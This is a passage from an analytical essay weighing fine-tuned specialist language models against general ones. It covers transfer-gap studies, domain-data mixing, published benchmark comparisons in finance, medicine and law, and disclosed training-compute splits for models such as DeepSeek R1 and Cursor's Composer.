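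The base may have been weak. Longpre and colleagues report that it was trained on 1 billion tokens, which may be a misprint and would be less than 1% of the data the from-scratch models needed to take the lead. English made up only 5% of its training data and each of the other languages 1.4%. A base with more training, or more of the target language, would presumably keep its lead for longer. These factors can't fully explain the results, though, because from-scratch training converged fastest in English, the base's most common training language. Longpre and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the differences between languages.

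They also fitted a rule for how the crossover depends on model size, but the paper prints it with two different coefficients. Only the smaller one agrees with the experiments:

$$C \approx 1.1 \times 10^6 \times N^{1.65}$$

Here $C$ is the compute at which training from scratch overtakes fine-tuning, excluding the compute used to train the base model. Dividing by $6N$ gives about 206 billion tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 470 billion for a 7-billion-parameter one. An organisation with 2 trillion tokens of text from its own domain would therefore do better to train from scratch at either size, but few organisations have that much. The crossover for the 7-billion-parameter model is 47,000 times the hospital's 10 million tokens. Repeating those tokens wouldn't make up the difference, because repeated data has diminishing value, which the rule ignores.

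A related concern is that the base model may itself have trained for too long. Small open models are now likely candidates, because many of the best models with fewer than 7 billion parameters train on 4 to 30 trillion tokens, according to Seto and colleagues. They cite Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that such overtraining led to worse results after fine-tuning. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) tested for this directly in models grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and then trained on very large amounts of further data. There was a slight sign that models with a longer first stage of training ended up behind, but random variation between runs could explain it. A modified version of the paper's fitted curve predicts that these models would fall behind at amounts of data too large to test.

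I expect ossification to matter mainly to developers with hundreds of billions of tokens from one domain, or to anyone training very small models for narrow tasks.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the model but not the amount of pretraining, so their formula can't show whether a longer-trained base would help. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a small study for Epoch AI, did the reverse. He kept one size of model, 2.8 billion parameters, and took 15 snapshots from its pretraining, after between 0.5 and 299 billion tokens. He fine-tuned each snapshot on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, 750 runs in all, and fitted the results to

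$$L(p, f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss, $p$ the number of pretraining steps and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero as pretraining continues, but only fine-tuning data can reduce the contribution of the transfer gap $G$ to the loss, through the factor $f^{-\beta}$.

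The gap was 0.166 for recent mathematics papers and 2.570 for biographies of people in a fantasy world, which GPT-3.5 wrote from the output of a simulation. This makes sense because a model can learn a lot about mathematical writing from other mathematical writing, but it can't learn from web text who married into an imaginary royal family.

The fitted values also give an estimate of how much further pretraining could lower the loss. By the end of pretraining (143,000 steps), $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ had fallen to about 0.040 for the mathematics papers and 0.049 for the biographies. Unlimited further pretraining would remove only that term, which would cut the reducible part of the loss (everything except $E$) by about 20% for mathematics but only 2% for the biographies. Ten times more fine-tuning data would cut it by 13% for mathematics and 25% for the biographies. The table gives the same calculation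 for all five datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap $G$ | Irreducible loss $E$ | Share of reducible loss that unlimited further pretraining would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 1.758 | 20% |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 2.677 | 2% |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 1.373 | 18% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 1.367 | 7% |
| Invented biographies | 2.570 | 0.538 | 2% |

The cat genome has a slightly smaller gap than the Enron emails, which is surprising because the emails were in the pretraining data and DNA has nothing to do with English. Barnett's explanation is that the model could learn little from the genome, as the high value of $E$ suggests. A file of random digits would also have a tiny gap, because a model can't improve once it assigns equal probability to every digit. A small $G$ can mean either that general pretraining covers the task well or that the data has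 little structure to learn. The last column helps to separate these cases, since the genome resembles the biographies by that measure.

These numbers are rough. The 95% interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17, so more pretraining might remove far more than 20%. The fine-tuning sets were also tiny, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, and the largest was only about as long as two hospital letters. All 750 runs together took $4.8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, less than the hospital's single fine-tuning run. Applying the curve to the hospital's 10 million tokens would mean extrapolating to 9,000 times the size of the largest set. The formula also cannot represent ossification, because in it more pretraining always lowers the loss.

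Barnett didn't test whether the gap depends on model size. He speculates that larger models have smaller gaps, which would fit Hernandez and colleagues' finding that transfer improves with model size. If so, a task that needs its own data today might need less of it with a larger base. A larger base seems unlikely to help much with the invented biographies, since the missing facts aren't in the pretraining data.

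### Mixing domain data into pretraining

If general text can't close the gap, a developer can include domain data in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* tests this approach. It usually compares two models with 1 billion parameters, each pretrained on 200 billion tokens. One model's pretraining data is all general web text, while the other's also includes the domain dataset, repeated as necessary to make up 0.1% to 5% of the tokens. Both models are then fine-tuned on the domain dataset until their loss on held-out text stops falling.

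The three domains were chemistry, music in symbolic notation and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. Early mixing helped in all of them:

| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
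| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |

In the last column, the larger model had the same general pretraining and then the same fine-tuning. A figure of 100% would mean that the small model with early domain data matched it, so the small model outperformed the larger one only on proofs. Early mixing raised multiple-choice accuracy by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and up to 4 in music theory, more than one might expect from the small changes in loss.

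The proposed explanation is overfitting. A model fine-tuned on 300 million tokens starts to memorise them after about five passes, and its loss on new text then rises. During pretraining, mixing the domain data with general text slows memorisation, so the model could make 33 passes over the domain data and still overfit less in later fine-tuning. Replay during fine-tuning helped a little but didn't eliminate the difference.

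The benefit was greater when the base model's pretraining data included less of the domain. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%. Standard measures of similarity between datasets predicted the benefit in the Japanese test but gave conflicting results for the three main domains, and one ranked music, which gained the most, as the closest to web text.

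With small datasets of 3 or 30 million tokens of music, the advantage of early mixing faded or reversed as pretraining got longer, because the model saw the same data too many times. Adding the 30-million-token dataset only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better, but with 3 million tokens the model overfitted even then. The hospital's dataset, at 10 million tokens, is between these sizes, so the hospital would probably gain little from mixing its data into pretraining even if it could afford to.

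DatologyAI, which ran the study, sells data curation and benefits if customers conclude that they should prepare data for their own pretraining runs. It treated the alternative fairly in some respects, searching for the best fine-tuning settings for both models and reporting the cases in which early mixing failed.

The bigger problem is the baseline, which was trained on only 200 billion tokens. A company that wants to fine-tune a small model today would download one trained on 4 to 30 trillion, which is 20 to 150 times as many. If the best saving in the study, 1.75 times, held at larger scale, 200 billion tokens with early mixing would be worth about 350 billion without it, still far less than 4 trillion. The advantage of early mixing might grow with scale, as it did between 300 million and 3 billion parameters, and overtrained bases might be harder to adapt. But the experiment doesn't establish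 that a company should train its own small model instead of downloading a good one.

The same caution applies to the study's break-even of about one trillion served tokens. The $6ND$ and $2N$ rules give an even lower figure, around 0.3 trillion. But the models behind both figures were equally good only on proofs, and in chemistry the one that used less compute was clearly worse.

### One model for many domains

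A developer of a shared base could also use early mixing by adding data from many domains to one pretraining run. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* tested only one domain at a time, and the model became noticeably worse at general text when domain data reached 10% of the tokens. Five domains at 2% each would also total 10%, although a varied 10% may do less harm than 10% from one small dataset.

A model of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. Seto and colleagues demonstrate this by training a tiny model, with 12.9 million parameters, on two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, it was always better to keep training one shared model. When the books had half their entries or none in common and the training budget was tight, it was best to use 20% to 40% of the budget on a shared model and then split it into two copies. With more shared training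 than that, accuracy fell because one model couldn't memorise both books.

Real domains have more in common than random phone numbers do. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the data, or 3.84 times the compute, to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any. Training four separate models like the original would take 4 times the compute. Sharing one model therefore saves only about 4% of training compute, and the larger model uses 40% more compute to process each token.

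The larger saving is in data. The shared model needs 32% less text in each language, because training on one language improves its performance in the others. This saving matters a lot for Swahili but very little for English. The results also qualify the assumption behind the most favourable cost calculations, that one base can serve every task without losing quality or growing in size. Languages may be an unusually hard case, since each has its own vocabulary, while the hospital's ten jobs all use the same medical English.

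Splitting a model after shared training can also compete with making it larger. Seto and colleagues compared 16 copies of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, each specialized in one domain, with a single 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with the same total compute. The copies scored 0.6% better on question answering and each took less compute to run, though copies with 1.3 billion parameters did worse than the single large model. A user has to store all 16 copies to get the full benefit. In a smaller test, using only two per task lowered accuracy by around one to three points.

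### Transfer in the reinforcement learning stage

All of these experiments concern predicting text. Hernandez and colleagues listed reinforcement learning among the settings where their results might not hold.

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a billing code is three tokens long and an untrained model chooses each token at random from 50,000 possibilities, it will get the code right about once in $10^{14}$ attempts. A pretrained model that is right one time in twenty can start learning immediately. For tasks like this, the base model determines whether reinforcement learning works at all, so its benefit can't be expressed as a multiplier on the amount of data.

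Games are the main exception. In self-play, one side usually wins however badly both play, so even a model with random weights gets a useful training signal. A perfect simulator can also supply as many games as the developer has the compute to run. According to Hernandez and colleagues, AlphaZero played 140 million games of Go. Hospitals have no simulator that can generate realistic patients on that scale.

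*The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites two studies on reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on final outcomes could handle new variants of a task, while models fine-tuned on examples tended to memorise them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the base model's existing behaviour, which would explain why it causes less forgetting. If that is right, several tasks could share one reinforcement learning stage and interfere with each other less than they would under fine-tuning. Both studies adapt pretrained models, so neither measures how much a larger or longer-trained base would save in this stage.

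## Comparisons between finished specialist and general models

Controlled experiments use small models and mostly measure how well they predict text. But a hospital choosing a product wants to know which finished model does the job better and what each costs to run. The usual way to find out is to give the models the same questions from the relevant field and compare their scores and prices.

Comparing finished models tests them at the sizes people use, but it gives much weaker evidence about the effect of specialising. Two finished models usually differ in size, training data and release date as well, so a general model may win only because it is newer and its developer used more compute. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, which outsiders can't check when the developer keeps that data secret. The comparison is most informative when one model is the other's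 base, because then the size and most of the training are the same.

Many people conclude from such comparisons that each new general model overtakes the last specialist, which would make specialists a poor investment.

### Finance

The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a model with 50.6 billion parameters from the financial data company Bloomberg. Bloomberg trained it from random weights on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial text (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). The run lasted 53 days on 512 chips and used $2.36 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The $6ND$ rule gives a lower figure, $1.7 \times 10^{23}$, mostly because it leaves out computation that the chips repeated to save memory. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival open project, estimates the cost at $2.67 million.

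BloombergGPT did clearly better on financial tests than three open general models of the time. One of them, BLOOM, was trained with 2.24 times as much compute, although only a third of its training data was in English. So the financial text seems to have helped at roughly equal compute.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), which came partly from JPMorgan's AI research group, compared it with BloombergGPT on several of the same tests. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT scored slightly higher at identifying the names of people and companies.

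Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly 90 times as much as BloombergGPT's. The result therefore shows only that financial text couldn't make up for so large a difference in compute, not that it is useless. Bloomberg's training data was also less exclusive than it sounds. Web pages from financial sites made up 42% of the tokens, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis only 0.7%.

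### Medicine

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), a Microsoft study, compared Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical adaptation of its general model PaLM 2, with GPT-4, which the researchers adapted by prompting alone. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) explains their method, Medprompt. For each exam question, a program finds similar questions with known answers and puts them in the prompt, with step-by-step explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then reasons through the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

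This method requires no medical expertise. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored just over 90% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. It made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, which implies that the specialist got 13 or 14 questions per hundred wrong. Microsoft sells access to GPT-4 and had an interest in this result. The two systems were also built on different base models, so a medically tuned GPT-4 might have done better still.

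Jeong, Lipton and Oberst (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, controlled for differences between base models by comparing seven medical language models with the exact models they were adapted from. Other groups had made the medical models by continued pretraining on public biomedical text. The study chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt chosen to suit the medical model can make its base look worse. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The rest showed no statistically significant difference.

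An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), covers ten language models and adds questions about clinical notes. Nearly all of the medical models still failed to improve consistently on their base models, even after both were fine-tuned further on the test task. This is probably because general pretraining already includes a lot of public medical text, so the transfer gap for exam questions is small. A hospital's own records are not on the web, and these tests can't measure how much continued pretraining on them would help.

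Later results are mixed. *From Medprompt to o1* found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, generally beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, even without special prompting. But Google reported in 2025 that its medical model MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored about 88% on MedQA, compared with about 75% for the general Gemma 3 model it came from. So adaptation can still improve a small open model a lot, although MedGemma fell slightly short of GPT-4's score from 2023. That improvement could be useful to a hospital that must run a small model on its own machines, but otherwise the exam results favour a good general model.

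### Law

The most detailed recent comparison of a specialist model with its base comes from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe adapting Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B. They first changed the model's values, then continued its pretraining on legal, tax and news content, and finally trained it on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores in percent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison.

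| Tests | Thomson | Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (average of 10) | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Tax (average of 2) | 85.1 | 81.9 | 86.3 |
| Long documents | 75.3 | 53.0 | 75.2 |
| Factuality | 73.7 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 39.9 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 97.3 | 51.5 | 82.8 |
| Overall (average of 24) | 78.5 | 73.0 | 79.5 |

The overall gain of 5.5 points overstates the effect of specialising in law. Without the political neutrality test, the gain is 3.7 points. The improvement on long documents also has little to do with legal text, because Snowdon, an intermediate version in which only the model's values had been changed, already scored 74.6%. Chen and colleagues report forgetting only in coding, but their table also shows drops of 2.5 points in factuality and 6.4 points on a robustness test.

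The gain of about 5 points in law is better evidence for specialisation. The comparison used the same tests and prompts for both models, and Thomson scored higher on all ten tests. However, Thomson Reuters designed or ran all of these tests itself, so independent confirmation would make the evidence much stronger.

A second set of results combines the effects of the model and its sources. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, describe a test on 53 legal research questions in which Thomson could search Westlaw and the company's other legal content, while its competitors could search only the web. According to Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, the cited sources supported 83% of Thomson's claims, against 65% and 68% for two leading general models. In LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026), a legal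 technology journalist asks how the general models would do with the same access. Hron replied that the company had tried this with a simpler search tool. On a broader score, the four models ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 and Thomson got 0.89, so at least one general model did better. Much of Thomson's original advantage therefore probably came from the documents, and a publisher could get that benefit by letting a general model search its archive.

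Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, adapted the open model Kimi K3 with a LoRA add-on and reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, according to its *Tenet Research Preview*. In each, the model had to search a client's files and write a document such as a memo. The training used about 150 chips for two months.

The main test is Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model completes a task only if its work meets every criterion on a checklist. Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet, reports in *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* that Tenet scored 19.7% and Kimi K3 scored 10.8%. The cost per task was almost the same, at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for Kimi K3.

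That is nearly twice as many completed tasks, but the underlying improvement may be much smaller. Suppose every task has 50 criteria, which is the average in Harvey's training tasks, and a model meets each one independently with probability $p$. It completes the whole task with probability $p^{50}$. A score of 10.8% then corresponds to $p = 95.6\%$, and 19.7% to $p = 96.8\%$. Tenet would make about a quarter fewer mistakes. Whether that doubles its value to a law firm depends on whether a memo with one mistake is useless or takes five minutes to fix. (Kimi K3 scores 83.7% on the same benchmark in Chen and colleagues' results, presumably because they count individual criteria.)

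The test sets are also small. On the 120-task set, the difference is about 24 tasks completed against 13, which chance could partly explain. On a related 50-task benchmark for contract work, Tenet scored 11.3% and Kimi K3 9.3%, so Harvey's claim to the best result there depends on a lead of about one task over the base model.

Differences in software also affect these comparisons. On APEX Agents, a set of corporate law tasks from the data company Mercor, Fireworks AI reports that Tenet scored 74.0%, up from 58.8% for its base model, Kimi K3. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own software and took Kimi K3's score from Mercor. In Harvey's software, Kimi K3 scored 67.5%. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the software. Training added the other 6.5 points, which is still a real improvement on a benchmark Harvey hadn't trained for.

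### Narrow, repetitive tasks

Small specialists do best on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025) describes a test that compared a small fine-tuned model with six large general ones on classifying regulatory documents and the obligations in them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the general models. On anti-money-laundering rules, the small model's accuracy was 38% higher than Gemini's in relative terms. It cost one-eightieth as much to run and used an estimated 1/200 of the energy. On cryptocurrency rules, its accuracy was 72% higher in relative terms.

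Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Gemini must have scored below 73% on the first set and below 59% on the second. These are low scores for sorting documents into categories. One plausible reason is that the categories follow conventions that the small model learned from labelled examples and a general model has no way to know. If so, Gemini might do much better after fine-tuning on the same examples, or with enough of them in its prompt.

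An employee of RegGenome, the company that built the small model, wrote the study with the founder of the research project to which RegGenome belongs, so neither was neutral. The cost advantage is still believable for such a small model, and a regulator that processes documents constantly would save money even if the two models were equally accurate.

### Protein structure and weather

In all of these cases, the specialist reads and writes text, which general models also train on. Specialists trained from scratch have stayed competitive much longer in sciences where the data and outputs are not text.

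DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms (Jumper et al., *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). It learned mainly from around 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. The network has fewer than 100 million parameters, and its design includes some geometry, such as the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. A language model would have to learn such facts from examples, and web text contains few useful ones.

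Weather forecasting shows how large the difference in outputs can be. GraphCast, another DeepMind system, has 37 million parameters and trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues report that GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It describes the atmosphere with 227 quantities at each of about a million points. A ten-day forecast consists of 40 such descriptions, or more than 9 billion numbers, which GraphCast produces in less than a minute on one chip. If a language model with 32 billion parameters wrote each number as a single token, one forecast would take about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. That is five times the $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP used to pretrain the 1-billion-parameter toy base model in the hospital example.

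As of late 2026, no published test seems to show a general language model, working alone, matching systems like these at predicting protein structures or global weather. Their developers compared them with laboratory measurements and physics simulations, so their record partly reflects the lack of a general competitor. A general model can also run a specialist model as a tool, which makes the general model more useful to a scientist but doesn't replace the specialist.

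Sharing a base can still make sense within such a field. Microsoft trained Aurora (2025), a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately to predict air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone paths. A shared base saves work here because these tasks all depend on the same physics.

### Whether general models overtake specialists

The claim that general models overtake specialists fits BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 well. A legal model from Harvey may be another example. According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, Harvey abandoned the model after four general models from 2025 did better on the company's own benchmark. This source is a short answer on an investor research site, so it is not strong evidence. But Harvey later built Tenet, starting from a much better base model.

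Tenet's lead may not last long either. As of 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.1% and Kimi K3 scored 12.9% on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised version of Harvey's benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, therefore completed 2.1 times as many tasks as Kimi K3, while Tenet had completed 1.8 times as many as Kimi K3 on the earlier version. This is only a rough indication, because Vals AI doesn't list Tenet and the two versions aren't directly comparable.

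The ranking depends heavily on how the graders treat false statements. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work that contains a seriously misleading claim. On that version, Gemini 4 Argon falls to 3.9%, below Kimi K3 at 5.3%, while Meta's Muse Wonder Full leads with 13.1%. Kimi K3 scores 14.9% on Mercor's version, *Harvey LAB*. The gap between its two scores is 9.6 points, more than the 9 points that Tenet gained from training.

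Specialist models don't always keep their price advantage. Vals AI lists Muse Ember, another general model, with a score of 25% and a price of $0.12 a task, compared with $4.14 for Kimi K3. A firm that adapts a large open model to save money has to compete with falling prices for general models.

Private data might give a more lasting advantage. *Small but mighty* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a *Financial Times* article, describes a hedge fund that trained a model on how its own investment staff work. The model reportedly made almost 30% fewer errors than leading general models at a fourteenth of the cost. This account is second-hand, and the fund had reason to favour its own model, but the explanation is sensible because a new general model will not have learned the fund's internal judgements from the web.

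Being overtaken is also less of a problem for an adapted model, because its owner can adapt a better base. Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson Reuters has changed Thomson's base many times and expects to keep doing so. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost less than $450,000 of the project's roughly $40 million, and most of the rest went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. Bloomberg could also have reused its data, but it would have had to pay for pretraining again to get a better base of its own.

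## What disclosed training runs show about where compute goes

Many of the cost calculations above assumed that adaptation takes 1% of the compute used for the base. A few developers have published enough about real training runs to check this. The assumption fits the models of 2022 well. But one coding model from 2026 used more than five times as much compute for adaptation as for pretraining, according to its developer's figures.

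### The old ratio

OpenAI made InstructGPT in 2022 by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then used reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of answers people preferred. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together added 1.8% to the pretraining compute.

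According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later stages, until new methods for training reasoning models appeared around September 2024.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was one of the first reasoning models with published training costs. DeepSeek adapted it from the base version of V3, its general model. V3's technical report puts its training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours and post-training took 5,000. The rest went on teaching the model to handle longer texts. R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.3% of V3's total, at a cost of $294,000, according to the version of its paper that *Nature* published in 2025. Of those hours, 101,000 went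 to a trial model called R1-Zero, 41,000 to R1 itself and 5,000 to producing fine-tuning data.

The $294,000 covers only the adaptation of V3. Anyone without V3 would have to train an equivalent model first, which would bring the total to about $5.9 million. That total excludes salaries and, according to DeepSeek's report on V3, the cost of earlier research and experiments.

R1's share of the FLOP was probably smaller than its 5.3% share of the hours. Chips never reach their theoretical top speed, and they fall further short in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of the time generating attempts one token at a time. In an Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's top speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%. At the middle of both ranges, R1's share of the FLOP would be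 about 2.3%. The article's appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%, which would reduce R1's share to 0.7%.

Some large developers stayed near the old ratio for longer. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute after pretraining as during it. They think Google used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the AI industry, and they don't explain how they arrived at either number.

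### Cursor's Composer models

The clearest break with the old ratio comes from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool and trains its own coding models, called Composer. (SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and renamed the tool Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced in February that the company had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model it used for Composer 1. Compute used after pretraining now exceeded the compute used to pretrain the base. If nearly all of it was reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning must have used at least about 5% of the base's pretraining compute, so Composer 1 may have been close to the old ratio. Cursor didn't name the base, and a small base's pretraining compute is much easier to exceed than a large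 one's.

Composer 2 followed in March, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token. Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute in the finished model came from this base and the rest from Cursor's own training, so adaptation took about three times as much compute as the base.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. The first was continued pretraining on data that was mostly code. Cursor used most of this phase's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of 256,000 tokens so the model could work with large codebases. Cursor ended this phase with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

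Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective. It gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher in reinforcement learning. This suggests that more reinforcement learning can't fully replace a good base model, at least at that scale.

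The second phase was reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions. The model made several attempts at each task, such as fixing a bug, using the same tools as the finished product to read and edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor scored the attempts for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, then updated all of the model's weights. The model never trained on the same task twice. Each attempt needed its own virtual computer, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. They run on ordinary processors, so a count of FLOP on AI chips doesn't include the computation they use.

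On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it and 73.0% according to Moonshot. The extra training therefore helped a lot with the tasks that Cursor's customers bring, and perhaps very little with some others.

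The ratio of Cursor's own training compute to the base model's rose again with Composer 2.5, released in May. Cursor says on its website that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL", or 5.7 times the base's share. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, so Cursor's own training compute must have grown about 1.9-fold between the two models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the new model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to write it again. The score on a harder version of CursorBench rose from 52.2% to 63.2%.

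### How far to trust Cursor's shares

Nobody outside Cursor seems to have audited these figures, and the company had a reason to emphasise its own contribution. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed that its model was the foundation and referred to Cursor's "high-compute RL training", but gave no numbers (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Outsiders can't check the shares with the $6ND$ rule either, because they don't know how many tokens Cursor trained on. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

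Small rounding errors in the shares also produce large differences in the ratio. If adaptation's true share of Composer 2.5's compute were 83%, it would have taken 4.9 times the base's compute, and at 87% it would have taken 6.7 times. It is unclear whether the base's share includes the reinforcement learning that Moonshot had already done.

The unit used to measure compute matters more than any of this. Cursor probably means FLOP, since it used newer chips than many base models were trained on, which would make chip hours hard to compare. If the three-quarters share for Composer 2 instead referred to time on similar chips, adaptation would have taken 1.3 times the base model's FLOP rather than 3 times. This estimate uses Denain and Wu's ranges and treats all of Cursor's training as reinforcement learning. The lower range in their appendix gives 0.4 times. Even 0.4 times is about 40 times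 the old 1%, so the shift is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

The shares may also leave out some ongoing compute. Cursor says it keeps training Composer on interactions with real users and releases improved versions several times a day, which is closer to a continuous use of compute than to a single training run.

### OpenAI's reuse of a base

A developer can also reuse one base for its own successive models. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. By their account, all the improvement in OpenAI's models over 18 months came from the stages after pretraining. If they are right, OpenAI avoided at least three pretraining runs.

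They don't say how they know, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it. An April 2026 news report in The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, provides some indirect support. Its headline implies that neither GPT-5 nor the four versions between it and GPT-5.5 had a completely new base. But the article doesn't quote OpenAI on this point, and the outlet may have relied on the same rumours.

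OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed only the later change. In remarks read out on the podcast CoRecursive, he called Spud, the code name for GPT-5.5, "a new base, a new pre-train". His remark doesn't establish which base the earlier models used. Two separate pretraining runs can produce models with the same design, size and price, so outsiders can't identify the base by looking at the products.

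A base model could also be partly changed without being "fully retrained". Kourabi and Patel describe how OpenAI feeds data from its reinforcement learning projects into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A base model that goes through this repeatedly could become very different from the original without being retrained from random weights.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, whichever base it used. It would be the first GPT model to do so. Epoch AI argues that new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training match the result of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns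 that the tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. In this example, adaptation rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining, a much smaller change than Cursor reports.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, because it faced pressure from competitors and experiments on a larger model take longer and use more compute. A smaller base model can therefore be more useful than a better one when the developer needs to adapt it many times.

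This way of saving compute has a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months. After that, each tripling of reasoning training would at least double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing quickly again.

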